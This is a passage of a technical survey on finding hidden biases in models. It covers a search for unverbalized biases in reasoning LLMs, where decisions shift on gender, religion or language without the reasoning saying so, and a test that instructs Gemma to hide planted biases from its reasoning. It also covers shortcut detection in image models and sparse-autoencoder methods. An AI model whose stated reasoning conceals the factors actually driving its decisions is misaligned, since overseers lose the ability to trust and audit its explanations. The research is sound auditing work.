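The search begins by grouping the task's inputs into 10 clusters of similar texts and taking three from each. A language model (OpenAI's o3) reads these 30 inputs, without the audited model's answers, and proposes concepts that might sway a biased evaluator. It also writes one instruction for adding each concept to an input and another for removing it.

A second language model follows these instructions to write the positive and negative versions. For a gender concept, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" and swap the pronouns. A third model rates up to 100 pairs per concept for unrelated changes, and the search discards the concept if fewer than 75% of the pairs are free of them.

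The audited model then answers the original inputs. If its reasoning cites a concept in more than 30% of these answers, the search drops that concept because the model's use of it isn't hidden. The search tests the remaining concepts on 20 inputs from each cluster and doubles that number at each later stage. At every stage, it compares the model's decisions on the two versions of each input and drops any concept that the reasoning cites too often in discordant pairs, where the two decisions differ.

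To decide whether a difference is due to chance, the search uses *McNemar's test*. If a concept had no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. In its simplest form the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|D^+| - |D^-|)^2}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

and converts it into a p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the concept had no effect.

In an invented example with 2,000 pairs, the model accepts only the positive version in 100 pairs, only the negative version in 60, and makes the same decision on both versions in the rest. The effect is (100 − 60)/2,000, or 2 percentage points. The statistic is 40²/160 = 10, which gives p ≈ 0.0016. If the two counts had been 500 and 460, the effect would still be 2 points, but p would be about 0.20, because a gap of 40 could easily arise by chance when the decisions differ in 960 pairs.

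A p-value of 0.0016 would normally count as strong evidence, but the search tests many concepts. Testing 50 useless concepts at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce two or three false alarms on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/50 = 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The p-value in the invented example is above this stricter threshold, so the effect doesn't pass. Flips of 105 and 55 would give an effect of 2.5 points and p ≈ 0.00008, which would pass.

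Checking the results after every stage makes false positives more likely, so the search requires much stronger evidence early on. With a final threshold of 0.001, the p-value must be below about 0.000003 when half of the inputs have been used. The search also drops a concept once its estimated probability of reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early cut the cost of the main experiments by about a third, to roughly $5,000.

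### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025, on three tasks. The hiring task used 1,336 résumés from a study by Karvonen and Marks, while the 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications were synthetic. They tested each reported concept on between 766 and 2,500 inputs.

The search reported 52 unverbalized biases, some of them the same bias tested in different ways. Their effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table lists some of the larger or less expected ones.

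| Task | Change to the input | Model | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Fluent Spanish added | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |
| Hiring | Male instead of female | Claude Sonnet 4 | −5.1 |
| Loans | Formal instead of casual writing | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
| Loans | Flawless English instead of frequent errors | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
| Loans | Majority instead of minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | −3.7 |
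| Admissions | White-sounding instead of minority-sounding name | Gemma 3 12B | −5.8 |

The religion result came from adding a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (p < 0.000001, across 2,500 applications). It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

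Every reported gender bias favoured women, and every reported racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but have no direct evidence. The hiring task used only one software engineering job, so they could not check whether the preference for women would hold for nurses or chief executives.

The Spanish result could reflect a preference for people who speak several languages or an association with ethnicity. To tell which, Arcuschin and colleagues tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This pattern suggests an association with ethnicity, but none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for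 multiple tests. The four models also did not include QwQ-32B, the model with the original bias.

A concept can affect a model's decisions and still be absent from the results. Flawless English raised one model's acceptance rate in the hiring task by 21.5 points, but the search excluded it because it was mentioned in 79% of the model's reasoning. A short list of unverbalized biases can therefore mean that a model's reasoning openly mentions the factors that affect its decisions. The search found none for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, where its reasoning mentioned perceived minority status in 67.5% of ordinary responses. GPT-4.1's reasoning mentioned it in 6.0%, and the search listed that model's preference for minority applicants as an unverbalized bias.

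### Testing the search on planted biases

To measure how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 concepts from the loan task, they instructed the model to approve applications with a certain value and reject those without it. They tried each concept in both directions, for 80 cases in total. In half of the cases they told the model to hide the bias from its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly.

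The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and was right about the direction every time. It also correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The six biases it missed had significant effects, but the language model that checks the reasoning marked the concept as cited. Some of these concepts involved ethnicity or religion, where related words can appear in ordinary financial reasoning.

This detection rate is probably higher than the rate for natural biases, because an instruction to always approve one kind of applicant should produce a much larger effect than 3 or 4 points. The 20 concepts also came from the search's own proposals, so the experiment could not measure how often the search fails to propose a bias. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B, the ordinary search found a gender bias every time, a preference for formal writing four times, and a preference for ethnic minorities only twice.

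### When any rewording changes the answer

A language model may change its answer after an edit that should not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

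One proposed check is to compare every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the words, because larger edits change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of medical advice that reported effects of gender and writing style on two Llama models. Of 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline, only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. The other effects may still exist, since the study had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase can itself alter the meaning slightly.

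The same method did detect gender bias on Bias in Bios. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether each biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% probability into 38%. But the model was so confident about most biographies that the gender swap changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. A test that looks only at final answers can therefore miss a bias that would matter in close cases.

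Arcuschin and colleagues' search has no paraphrase baseline, but this matters less than it would for a simple count of changed answers. Random flips should go both ways equally often, and McNemar's test looks for an imbalance between the two directions. The gender results also provide a partial check on whether the "positive" versions were simply better written. Some concepts made the male version positive and others the female version, and the models favoured women either way. If writing quality explained the results, the favoured gender should have depended on which version was positive.

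### When an edit changes too much

Side effects of changing the input do not cancel out if they always push the result in one direction. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in tests of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When GPT-4o was asked to change only the sentiment of a text, it usually corrected typing errors too, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the effect of both changes.

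One solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a positive review with typing errors scores 5. Rewritten to be negative, it scores 4, and rewritten again to be positive, it scores 7. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that positive sentiment is worth 1 point, but the first rewrite also removed the typing errors. Neither rewrite has those errors, so the better estimate is 7 − 4 = 3. The correction works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score does not depend on the sentiment.

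Some attributes are hard to change without changing others, however good the rewriter is. In Arcuschin and colleagues' résumés, changing the length meant adding or deleting achievements. Replacing a community college with Harvard often replaced a two-year degree with a four-year one. An attempt to make applicants seem older also gave them more experience. The quality check removed all three concepts. Across the three tasks, it removed 42% of the concepts it examined. This filtering avoids false findings, but it leaves little evidence about bias from age, school prestige or résumé length.

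The check is also imperfect. A human rater scored 75 pairs on a five-point scale, and the scores were within one point of the language model's in 80% of cases. Some pairs that passed were odd, including one in which a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia had a Hindu affiliation.

### What the proposer leaves out and what a finding means

These systems can test only factors that a language model or a person proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues instruct the proposer to pay special attention to protected attributes, which may partly explain why gender and race dominate their results. A person can also add concepts to the list, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with the four languages. Guimard and colleagues see proposing biases and searching a model's errors as complementary, because a language model can suggest a factor missing from the audit set, while errors can reveal one that the language model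 would not suggest. For medical images, a language model might suggest the type of scanner, but a photograph search cannot test that suggestion if the scanner leaves no visible trace.

A confirmed effect may be legitimate. A patient's sex should affect some diagnoses, and fluent Spanish helps in a job with Spanish-speaking customers, although the job description in the hiring task did not ask for it. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore leave each finding for a person to investigate. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead judges which effects are legitimate before any training. The researchers developed a labelling policy with domain experts, then had an automated system label about 2,500 counterfactual pairs by whether the demographic information should affect a correct response. Their training method evens out the rewards only within pairs where that information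 should not matter.

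## Splitting an image model's activations into concepts

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a horse detector that relied on copyright tags. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.) A person listing possible biases would probably not think of copyright tags. The researchers found the tags without having to suspect them first, by analysing which pixels contributed to the detector's decisions. Newer methods analyse the network's activations instead of the pixels.

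### Clustering heatmaps

Their method, *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), starts by making a heatmap for each image. A heatmap gives every pixel a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues compute these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. At each layer, a neuron divides its share of the output, called its relevance R, among the neurons that fed into it:

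$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where z_ij is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

One heatmap explains one decision, and nobody can study thousands of them closely. SpRAy therefore shrinks the heatmaps to a common size (20 by 20 in the main experiments), links each one to its most similar neighbours, and looks for groups with few links between them. The links form a matrix W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. If D is a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links, then

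$$L = D - W$$

has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for every completely separate group. Real groups usually overlap a little, which makes these eigenvalues small but not zero. A jump in size after the first few eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are, and a person then looks at examples from each.

Clustering the heatmaps can expose a shared artefact because the same small object in the same corner produces similar heatmaps, even in photographs that otherwise look very different. Clustering the photographs themselves would mostly group them by colour and composition.

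### The horse photographs

The horse detector was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small regions of an image and feeds the result to a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy split its heatmaps for horse photographs into four groups. The detector responded to a horse and rider in one group, to hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and to a copyright tag in the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

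About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online picture collection. Erasing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the detector from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the detector classify the car as a horse.

The detector's reliance on the tags did not show in its benchmark score. Its average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranked horse photographs above others, was 80%, close to the 82% scored by a neural network that ignored the tags.

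That network also relied on a shortcut. The researchers had made its training images square by repeating the border pixels, which usually added a strip of plain blue sky to images of aeroplanes. SpRAy showed that the network used these strips to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

### What heatmaps cannot show

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which property of that part mattered. If the hair in a portrait is highlighted, the model could be responding to its colour, length or texture. An attribute that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast, has no specific location to highlight.

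Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested four other heatmap methods on models with planted biases. The researchers created these biases by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. All four methods highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they did poorly with the blurred background.

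The heatmaps also highlighted tags that the model ignored. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For hand X-rays, the biased model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 and an unbiased model's scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dog photographs, the biased model's scored 0.71 to 0.88 and the unbiased model's scored 0.73 to 0.81, so the heatmaps hardly distinguished the two models.

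In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. People who saw heatmaps from a biased model gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious cues. People who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. The heatmaps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The only group to reject it (median 2) had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the spurious one, instead of heatmaps.

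These difficulties persist with clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to recover hidden group labels from sets of 1,000 images in which the rarest groups had 10 members. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on synthetic images where the shortcut was a bright or dark background. On portraits with a watermark whose opacity varied, only 20% of the 30 images it put into one rare group belonged there.

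Clustering produced no usable groups for blond hair and gender in CelebA. The clusters often followed background colour, which suggests that background colour also happened to correlate with hair colour in the sample. On tissue slides from two hospitals, SpRAy picked out a black bar on a few images but missed the difference in tint between the hospitals.

Delzer and Bender also found that automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and draw the groups by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had introduced this way of using SpRAy for large datasets. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the bias could have repeated their better results. Their test was unusually hard because the rare groups were very small. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based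 Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025).

### From activations to concepts

Properties that overlap in an image, such as the colour and texture of a background, may be easier to separate in a network's later layers. Vitry and colleagues therefore look for biases in the activations just before the final class scores. Their method leaves the network unchanged and needs an audit set with class labels but no group labels.

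For each class, they take the audit images that the model assigns to it, cut them into small patches, enlarge each patch and run it through the network. This gives one activation per patch. They stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices, a technique called *non-negative matrix factorisation*:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

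The method minimises half the sum of the squared errors. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. With the 10 concepts used for Waterbirds and CelebA, 10 amounts represent the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 activation.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, the concept vector for feathers is (2, 0, 1), and the one for water is (0, 3, 0). A patch with the activation (4, 6, 2) then contains two units of each concept. No entry in either matrix can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. This tends to produce concepts that a person can recognise as parts of a scene. The activations can't contain negative numbers either, so the method takes them from a layer that has just replaced negative numbers with zeros.

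The method can only work if the bias appears as a separate concept. To check this, Vitry and colleagues used outlines of the birds in Waterbirds to measure what share of each concept's most typical patches was background. They reliably found a concept that was almost all background, and it was clearest with patches about 50 pixels wide and at least 10 concepts. On Colored MNIST, using too few concepts made it harder for a colour concept to emerge.

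### Finding the biased concepts with one gradient step

A list of concepts does not show which ones are spurious, since a bird classifier should have concepts for feathers as well as for water. Vitry and colleagues identify the spurious ones by asking what change to the activation would correct each of the model's mistakes.

When the model misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird, the missing evidence is probably the water, because the bird still has a waterbird's body. If it misclassifies a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, the bird's body can't explain the error, so the water is probably the misleading evidence. A biased concept such as water should therefore appear when the first kind of mistake is corrected and disappear when the second kind is. Concepts that define the class should change less consistently.

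To find the correction, the method computes the gradient of the loss L for the true class y. Training would use a gradient to adjust the network's weights, but here it adjusts the activation a:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(h(a), y)$$

where h is the last part of the network, which turns activations into class scores, and d is the step size. The method sets any negative numbers in a′ to zero. It then works out the amount of each concept before and after the step, keeping the concept vectors fixed.

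Let I_k(a) be 1 if activation a contains any of concept k and 0 if it contains none. For a given class, the false negatives (FN) are images of that class that the model assigns to another, and the false positives (FP) are images of other classes that it assigns to this one. The bias score of concept k is the mean of two terms:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|FN|}\sum_{FN}\big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{|FP|}\sum_{FP}\big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\right)$$

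Suppose the model makes 100 false negatives and 100 false positives for the waterbird class. The step adds the water concept to 75 of the false negatives and removes it from 5, a net gain of 70. It removes the concept from 62 of the false positives and adds it to 2, a net loss of 60. The score is (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65. The paper treats any concept that scores above 0.55 as biased, so this one would count. The score depends only on whether a concept is present, so strengthening the water concept in an image that already has it doesn't change the score.

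Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 using Waterbirds, where concepts above it averaged more than 80% background. They also chose the patch size and the number of concepts by checking which settings recovered the known bias, so they relied on knowing the bias, much as Liu and colleagues did when they tuned Just Train Twice on a labelled validation set. CelebA is a fairer test because Vitry and colleagues reused the Waterbirds settings there.

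The threshold also causes false alarms. In Colored MNIST models trained without colour bias, one to two concepts per model exceeded 0.55 on average. None exceeded 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would have avoided these errors, though it might also miss real biases.

### Removing the concepts while the model runs

To test whether the flagged concepts matter, Vitry and colleagues removed them from the activations of new images. They adapted the idea from a projection method in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. If B is the set of flagged concepts, u_k the amount of concept k in an activation and w_k its vector, the edited activation is

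$$a_{\text{sup}} = a - \sum_{k \in B} u_k\,w_k$$

They rescaled the result to the length of the original activation and passed it to the rest of the network. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 69.1% | 45.9% |
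| Waterbirds | Flagged | 86.4% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds | Random | 84.8% | 66.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 81.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA | Flagged | 94.9% | 86.4% | 53.8% |
| CelebA | Random | 94.1% | 79.3% | 45.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA without retraining. The Waterbirds result is convincing because removing random concepts didn't help the worst group. On CelebA, the result for removing random concepts has a standard error of 17.9 points, so the control can't rule out that removing other concepts would have worked as well.

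The corrected models remain far behind those that use group labels. Retraining only the last layer with group labels reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, and group DRO does about as well. Part of the gap on Waterbirds exists because the model was weak before correction. Liu and colleagues' standard model, a larger network, did better on the worst group than the corrected model did.

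On Colored MNIST, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0% when the audit set had the same colour bias as the training data, and to 15.0% when it had no colour bias. Removing random concepts lowered it further, to 11.1% and 4.6% respectively, so the flagged concepts were not arbitrary. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network mixes colour and shape so closely that removing one removes part of the other. Removing a concept can therefore reduce accuracy even when the concept correctly identifies the bias.

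### What the concepts show

Each concept comes with the patches that contain the most of it, and a separate image classifier suggests words for them. On Waterbirds, the words for the main landbird concept included "bamboo", and those for the waterbird concept included "wave" and "sea". Both sets of words match the backgrounds the dataset's creators used.

An autumn foliage concept appeared in about half of the runs and a coastline concept in about a fifth, so a single run can miss part of a bias. The foliage patches also included a bird's wing with a leaf-like pattern, so deleting the concept could remove some information about birds.

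The CelebA concepts are harder to interpret. They show hair, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds, and none simply represents gender. Vitry and colleagues correlated each concept's presence with the dataset's gender label, using a coefficient for yes-or-no variables. Among statistically significant correlations, the average was 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for other concepts. On Waterbirds, the averages for the background label were 0.39 and 0.15.

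The method may have failed to isolate gender. Gender affects many parts of a face at once, but each patch shows only one part, so the factorisation may have split a single bias into fragments such as lips and eyebrows. The researchers favour this explanation for the low correlations and suggest using patches of several sizes. Errors in CelebA's labels, which Delzer and Bender also mention, would lower the correlations further.

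Alternatively, the model may rely on cues that the gender label misses. It might associate blond hair with long hair, for example, and therefore fail on short-haired women as well as on most men. The background concept partly supports this interpretation. It had a correlation of 0.32 with the label for men, and Delzer and Bender also saw background colour emerge in CelebA, using a different method and a different sample of the photographs.

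The rise in worst-group accuracy is consistent with either reading, because hair length and make-up differ between men and women on average, so removing those concepts should help blond men in both cases. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in hair length would be a more direct test. The two readings could also both be partly right, since a model can predict hair colour without a single concept of gender if several visible cues are predictive enough.

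### What the method needs

The gradient step requires the true class of each audit image, and the score is averaged over the model's mistakes. Vitry and colleagues say the method is most informative when the model makes many mistakes. On Colored MNIST, the scores were less reliable when the audit set had the same bias as the model, because fewer images contradicted the shortcut. For models that rarely make mistakes, they suggest collecting deliberately difficult images or images from a different source.

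The audit images must also contain the spurious attribute, or no patch will show it. Even then, the model may treat one value of an attribute as the default and barely encode it. In Colored MNIST, most 9s were grey, and no run produced a bias concept for that class.

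## Using sparse autoencoders to find biased features

With ten concepts per class, Vitry and colleagues could separate water from birds but could not isolate gender in CelebA. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) splits a network's activations into thousands of concepts. It learns them without attribute labels and, unlike the gradient method, doesn't need the model's mistakes. A person or a program can then look for concepts that affect the model's decisions but are irrelevant to its task.

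### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In an SAE, the input is an activation x from the model under study. An *encoder* turns x into a longer list of numbers h, and a *decoder* uses h to build an approximation of x, written x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E) \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

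Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in h is the strength of one *feature*, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction in activation space. The approximation x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

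The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a poorer reconstruction.

For example, the activation for the word "she" in a nurse's biography might be 3 times a direction for female pronouns plus 2 times a direction for medical text, with every other feature at zero. A collection of texts covers many concepts, but any one passage contains only a few. A feature for a recurring pattern therefore helps the SAE reconstruct many activations while keeping most features at zero. If female pronouns are such a pattern, the SAE can learn a feature for them even though nobody has labelled gender. Single neurons are less useful for this because each one tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

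The features have no names at first. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they share, or asks a language model to guess. One way to score a guess is to have a language model use it to predict which other texts will activate the feature.

The dictionary of features also has flaws. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that about 20% of the features in standard SAEs with roughly 4,000 features never became active. Sparsity can also split a general concept across several features. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that responds to only 95% of such words, because more specific features respond to the rest. Gender could be split across many features in the same way.

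### SHIFT: a person judges the features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on a bias that could not be found from a model's mistakes. Their training set, drawn from Bias in Bios, contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly, so a first model had no exceptions to get wrong. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

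The classifier was a linear one that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers had trained SAEs on several components in every layer of that model, each with 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's performance on the training data, and keep the features with large effects.
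2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The first step measures a feature's effect by removing it. If a is the feature's strength on input x, and m is the classifier's loss, the effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a; x) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

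A feature whose removal raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.5 has an effect of 0.4. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a gradient of −0.2 has an estimated effect of 0.4. To make the estimates more accurate, they used gradients at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

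This left 67 features to inspect. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most in a large general text collection, and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed the feature. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

The table shows the results on the balanced test set. "Gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

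| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 SAE features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

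SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy by 51.6 points without group labels. Further training added 13 points, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. Presumably the classifier could not easily relearn gender after SHIFT had removed the features carrying it. Removing neurons instead worked much less well, even when Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose them. They also tried to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

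The person's judgement replaces the group labels. Instead of labelling every biography by gender, the person makes 67 decisions about features, such as that female-associated language is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. These decisions also supply the outside information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary. The same training data could have been used for a classifier meant to predict gender, but the person should then have kept the gender features and removed those for nursing.

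The experiment is weaker as a test of discovery. Marks and colleagues chose gender as the spurious cue and then judged the features themselves, so they knew what to look for. Gender is also a familiar bias with obvious signs in text. A person might struggle to judge a feature for the writing style of one hospital's records, or one that mixes nursing and femininity.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a paper on SAEs specialised for rare concepts, repeats the SHIFT experiment without a human judge. It tests removing 1 to 200 of the features that most affect gender accuracy on the balanced set, and selects the number that gives the best profession accuracy on development data. This makes SAEs easier to compare, but it reintroduces the need for gender labels.

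### Spurious correlation removal scores

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test called *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), one of eight tests in their SAEBench suite. As in SHIFT, they first train a linear classifier on data in which gender and profession are correlated. They then use gender labels to train a separate gender probe, and zero out the k SAE features that contribute most to that probe.

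According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), the test also adds back whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen features change. It does not retrain the classifier. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give the score as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

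where each A is a profession accuracy on balanced data. A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are gone, and A_oracle is that of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means that the removal recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. By this formula, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

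Published SCR scores are far lower. Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 features from one layer of Pythia-70M. They compared a single large SAE with a "boosted" set of eight, each trained to reconstruct what the earlier ones had missed.

| Professions | Single large SAE | Eight boosted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.029 |
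| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Even the best of these results recovered less than 7% of the lost accuracy. A combination of eight separately trained SAEs scored only 0.021 on professors and nurses. The researchers suggest that the combined set contains many near-copies of each gender feature, so removing 20 features leaves other copies in place.

A larger model gives higher scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested an SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion parameters. The SAE scored 0.174 when the test removed 10 features and 0.351 when it removed 500. SHIFT's advantage may come partly from removing features throughout the model, whereas these tests remove them from one layer. SHIFT also considers only features that affect the biased classifier, while SCR chooses features that matter to the gender probe.

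Researchers also use SCR to compare SAE designs. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, performed best of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Brzozowski and Chung changed SAE training so that each feature's encoder and decoder directions stay aligned. This improved SCR at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at once.

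Such comparisons may mean little. Chanin found that the SCR score does not reliably track an SAE's quality, and advises against using it at all. With 500 features removed, SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin also tested 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. The correlation between SCR and how well an SAE had recovered the true features was +0.65 when the test removed 10 features but −0.64 when it removed 500.

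Even a reliable SCR score would not measure how well a method discovers bias, because the gender probe already identifies which features to remove. A test of discovery would have to hide the biased attribute from the person or system choosing the features.

### ConceptScope: biases in image datasets

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE to look for biases in labelled image collections. The SAE is trained on the activations of CLIP, a model that links images with text. CLIP produces an activation for each small patch of an image, so the SAE can show where a concept appears. Averaging over the patches gives the concept's strength in the whole image. GPT-4o describes each concept in words for human readers, but the method doesn't use these descriptions.

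For each class, ConceptScope separates *target* concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, from *context* concepts, which are not. A sea turtle's shell is a target concept, and the beach is context. To tell them apart, the method covers up parts of each image and measures how well the rest matches the class name. It computes two averages over the images x of class y:

$$N = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ without } c)} \qquad S = \operatorname{avg}_x \frac{P(y \mid \text{only } c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

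P is the similarity that CLIP assigns to the image and the class name. N is high if concept c is necessary for recognising the class, and S is high if c is sufficient. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for a whole photograph, 0.15 without the shell and 0.27 for the shell alone. Then N is 0.30/0.15 = 2, S is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, and their mean is 1.45. If the similarity stays at 0.30 when the sand is covered, and is 0.12 for the sand alone, the mean for sand is 0.7.

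ConceptScope classifies a concept as a target if its mean is well above the average for the class. It flags any remaining concept as a bias if its strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above average.

ConceptScope uses CLIP's representation of a sea turtle where SHIFT uses a human judge. This makes the method automatic, but ConceptScope could miss a bias that CLIP also has. If CLIP relied on sand to recognise sea turtles, the method might classify sand as a target concept.

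Choi and Lim compared ConceptScope with slice discovery methods on precision-at-10, which here means the share of the ten highest-ranked images that show the known spurious attribute. The percentages after NICO++ show how strong the correlation is in the training data.

| Dataset | Domino | FACTS | ConceptScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90% | 100% | 100% |
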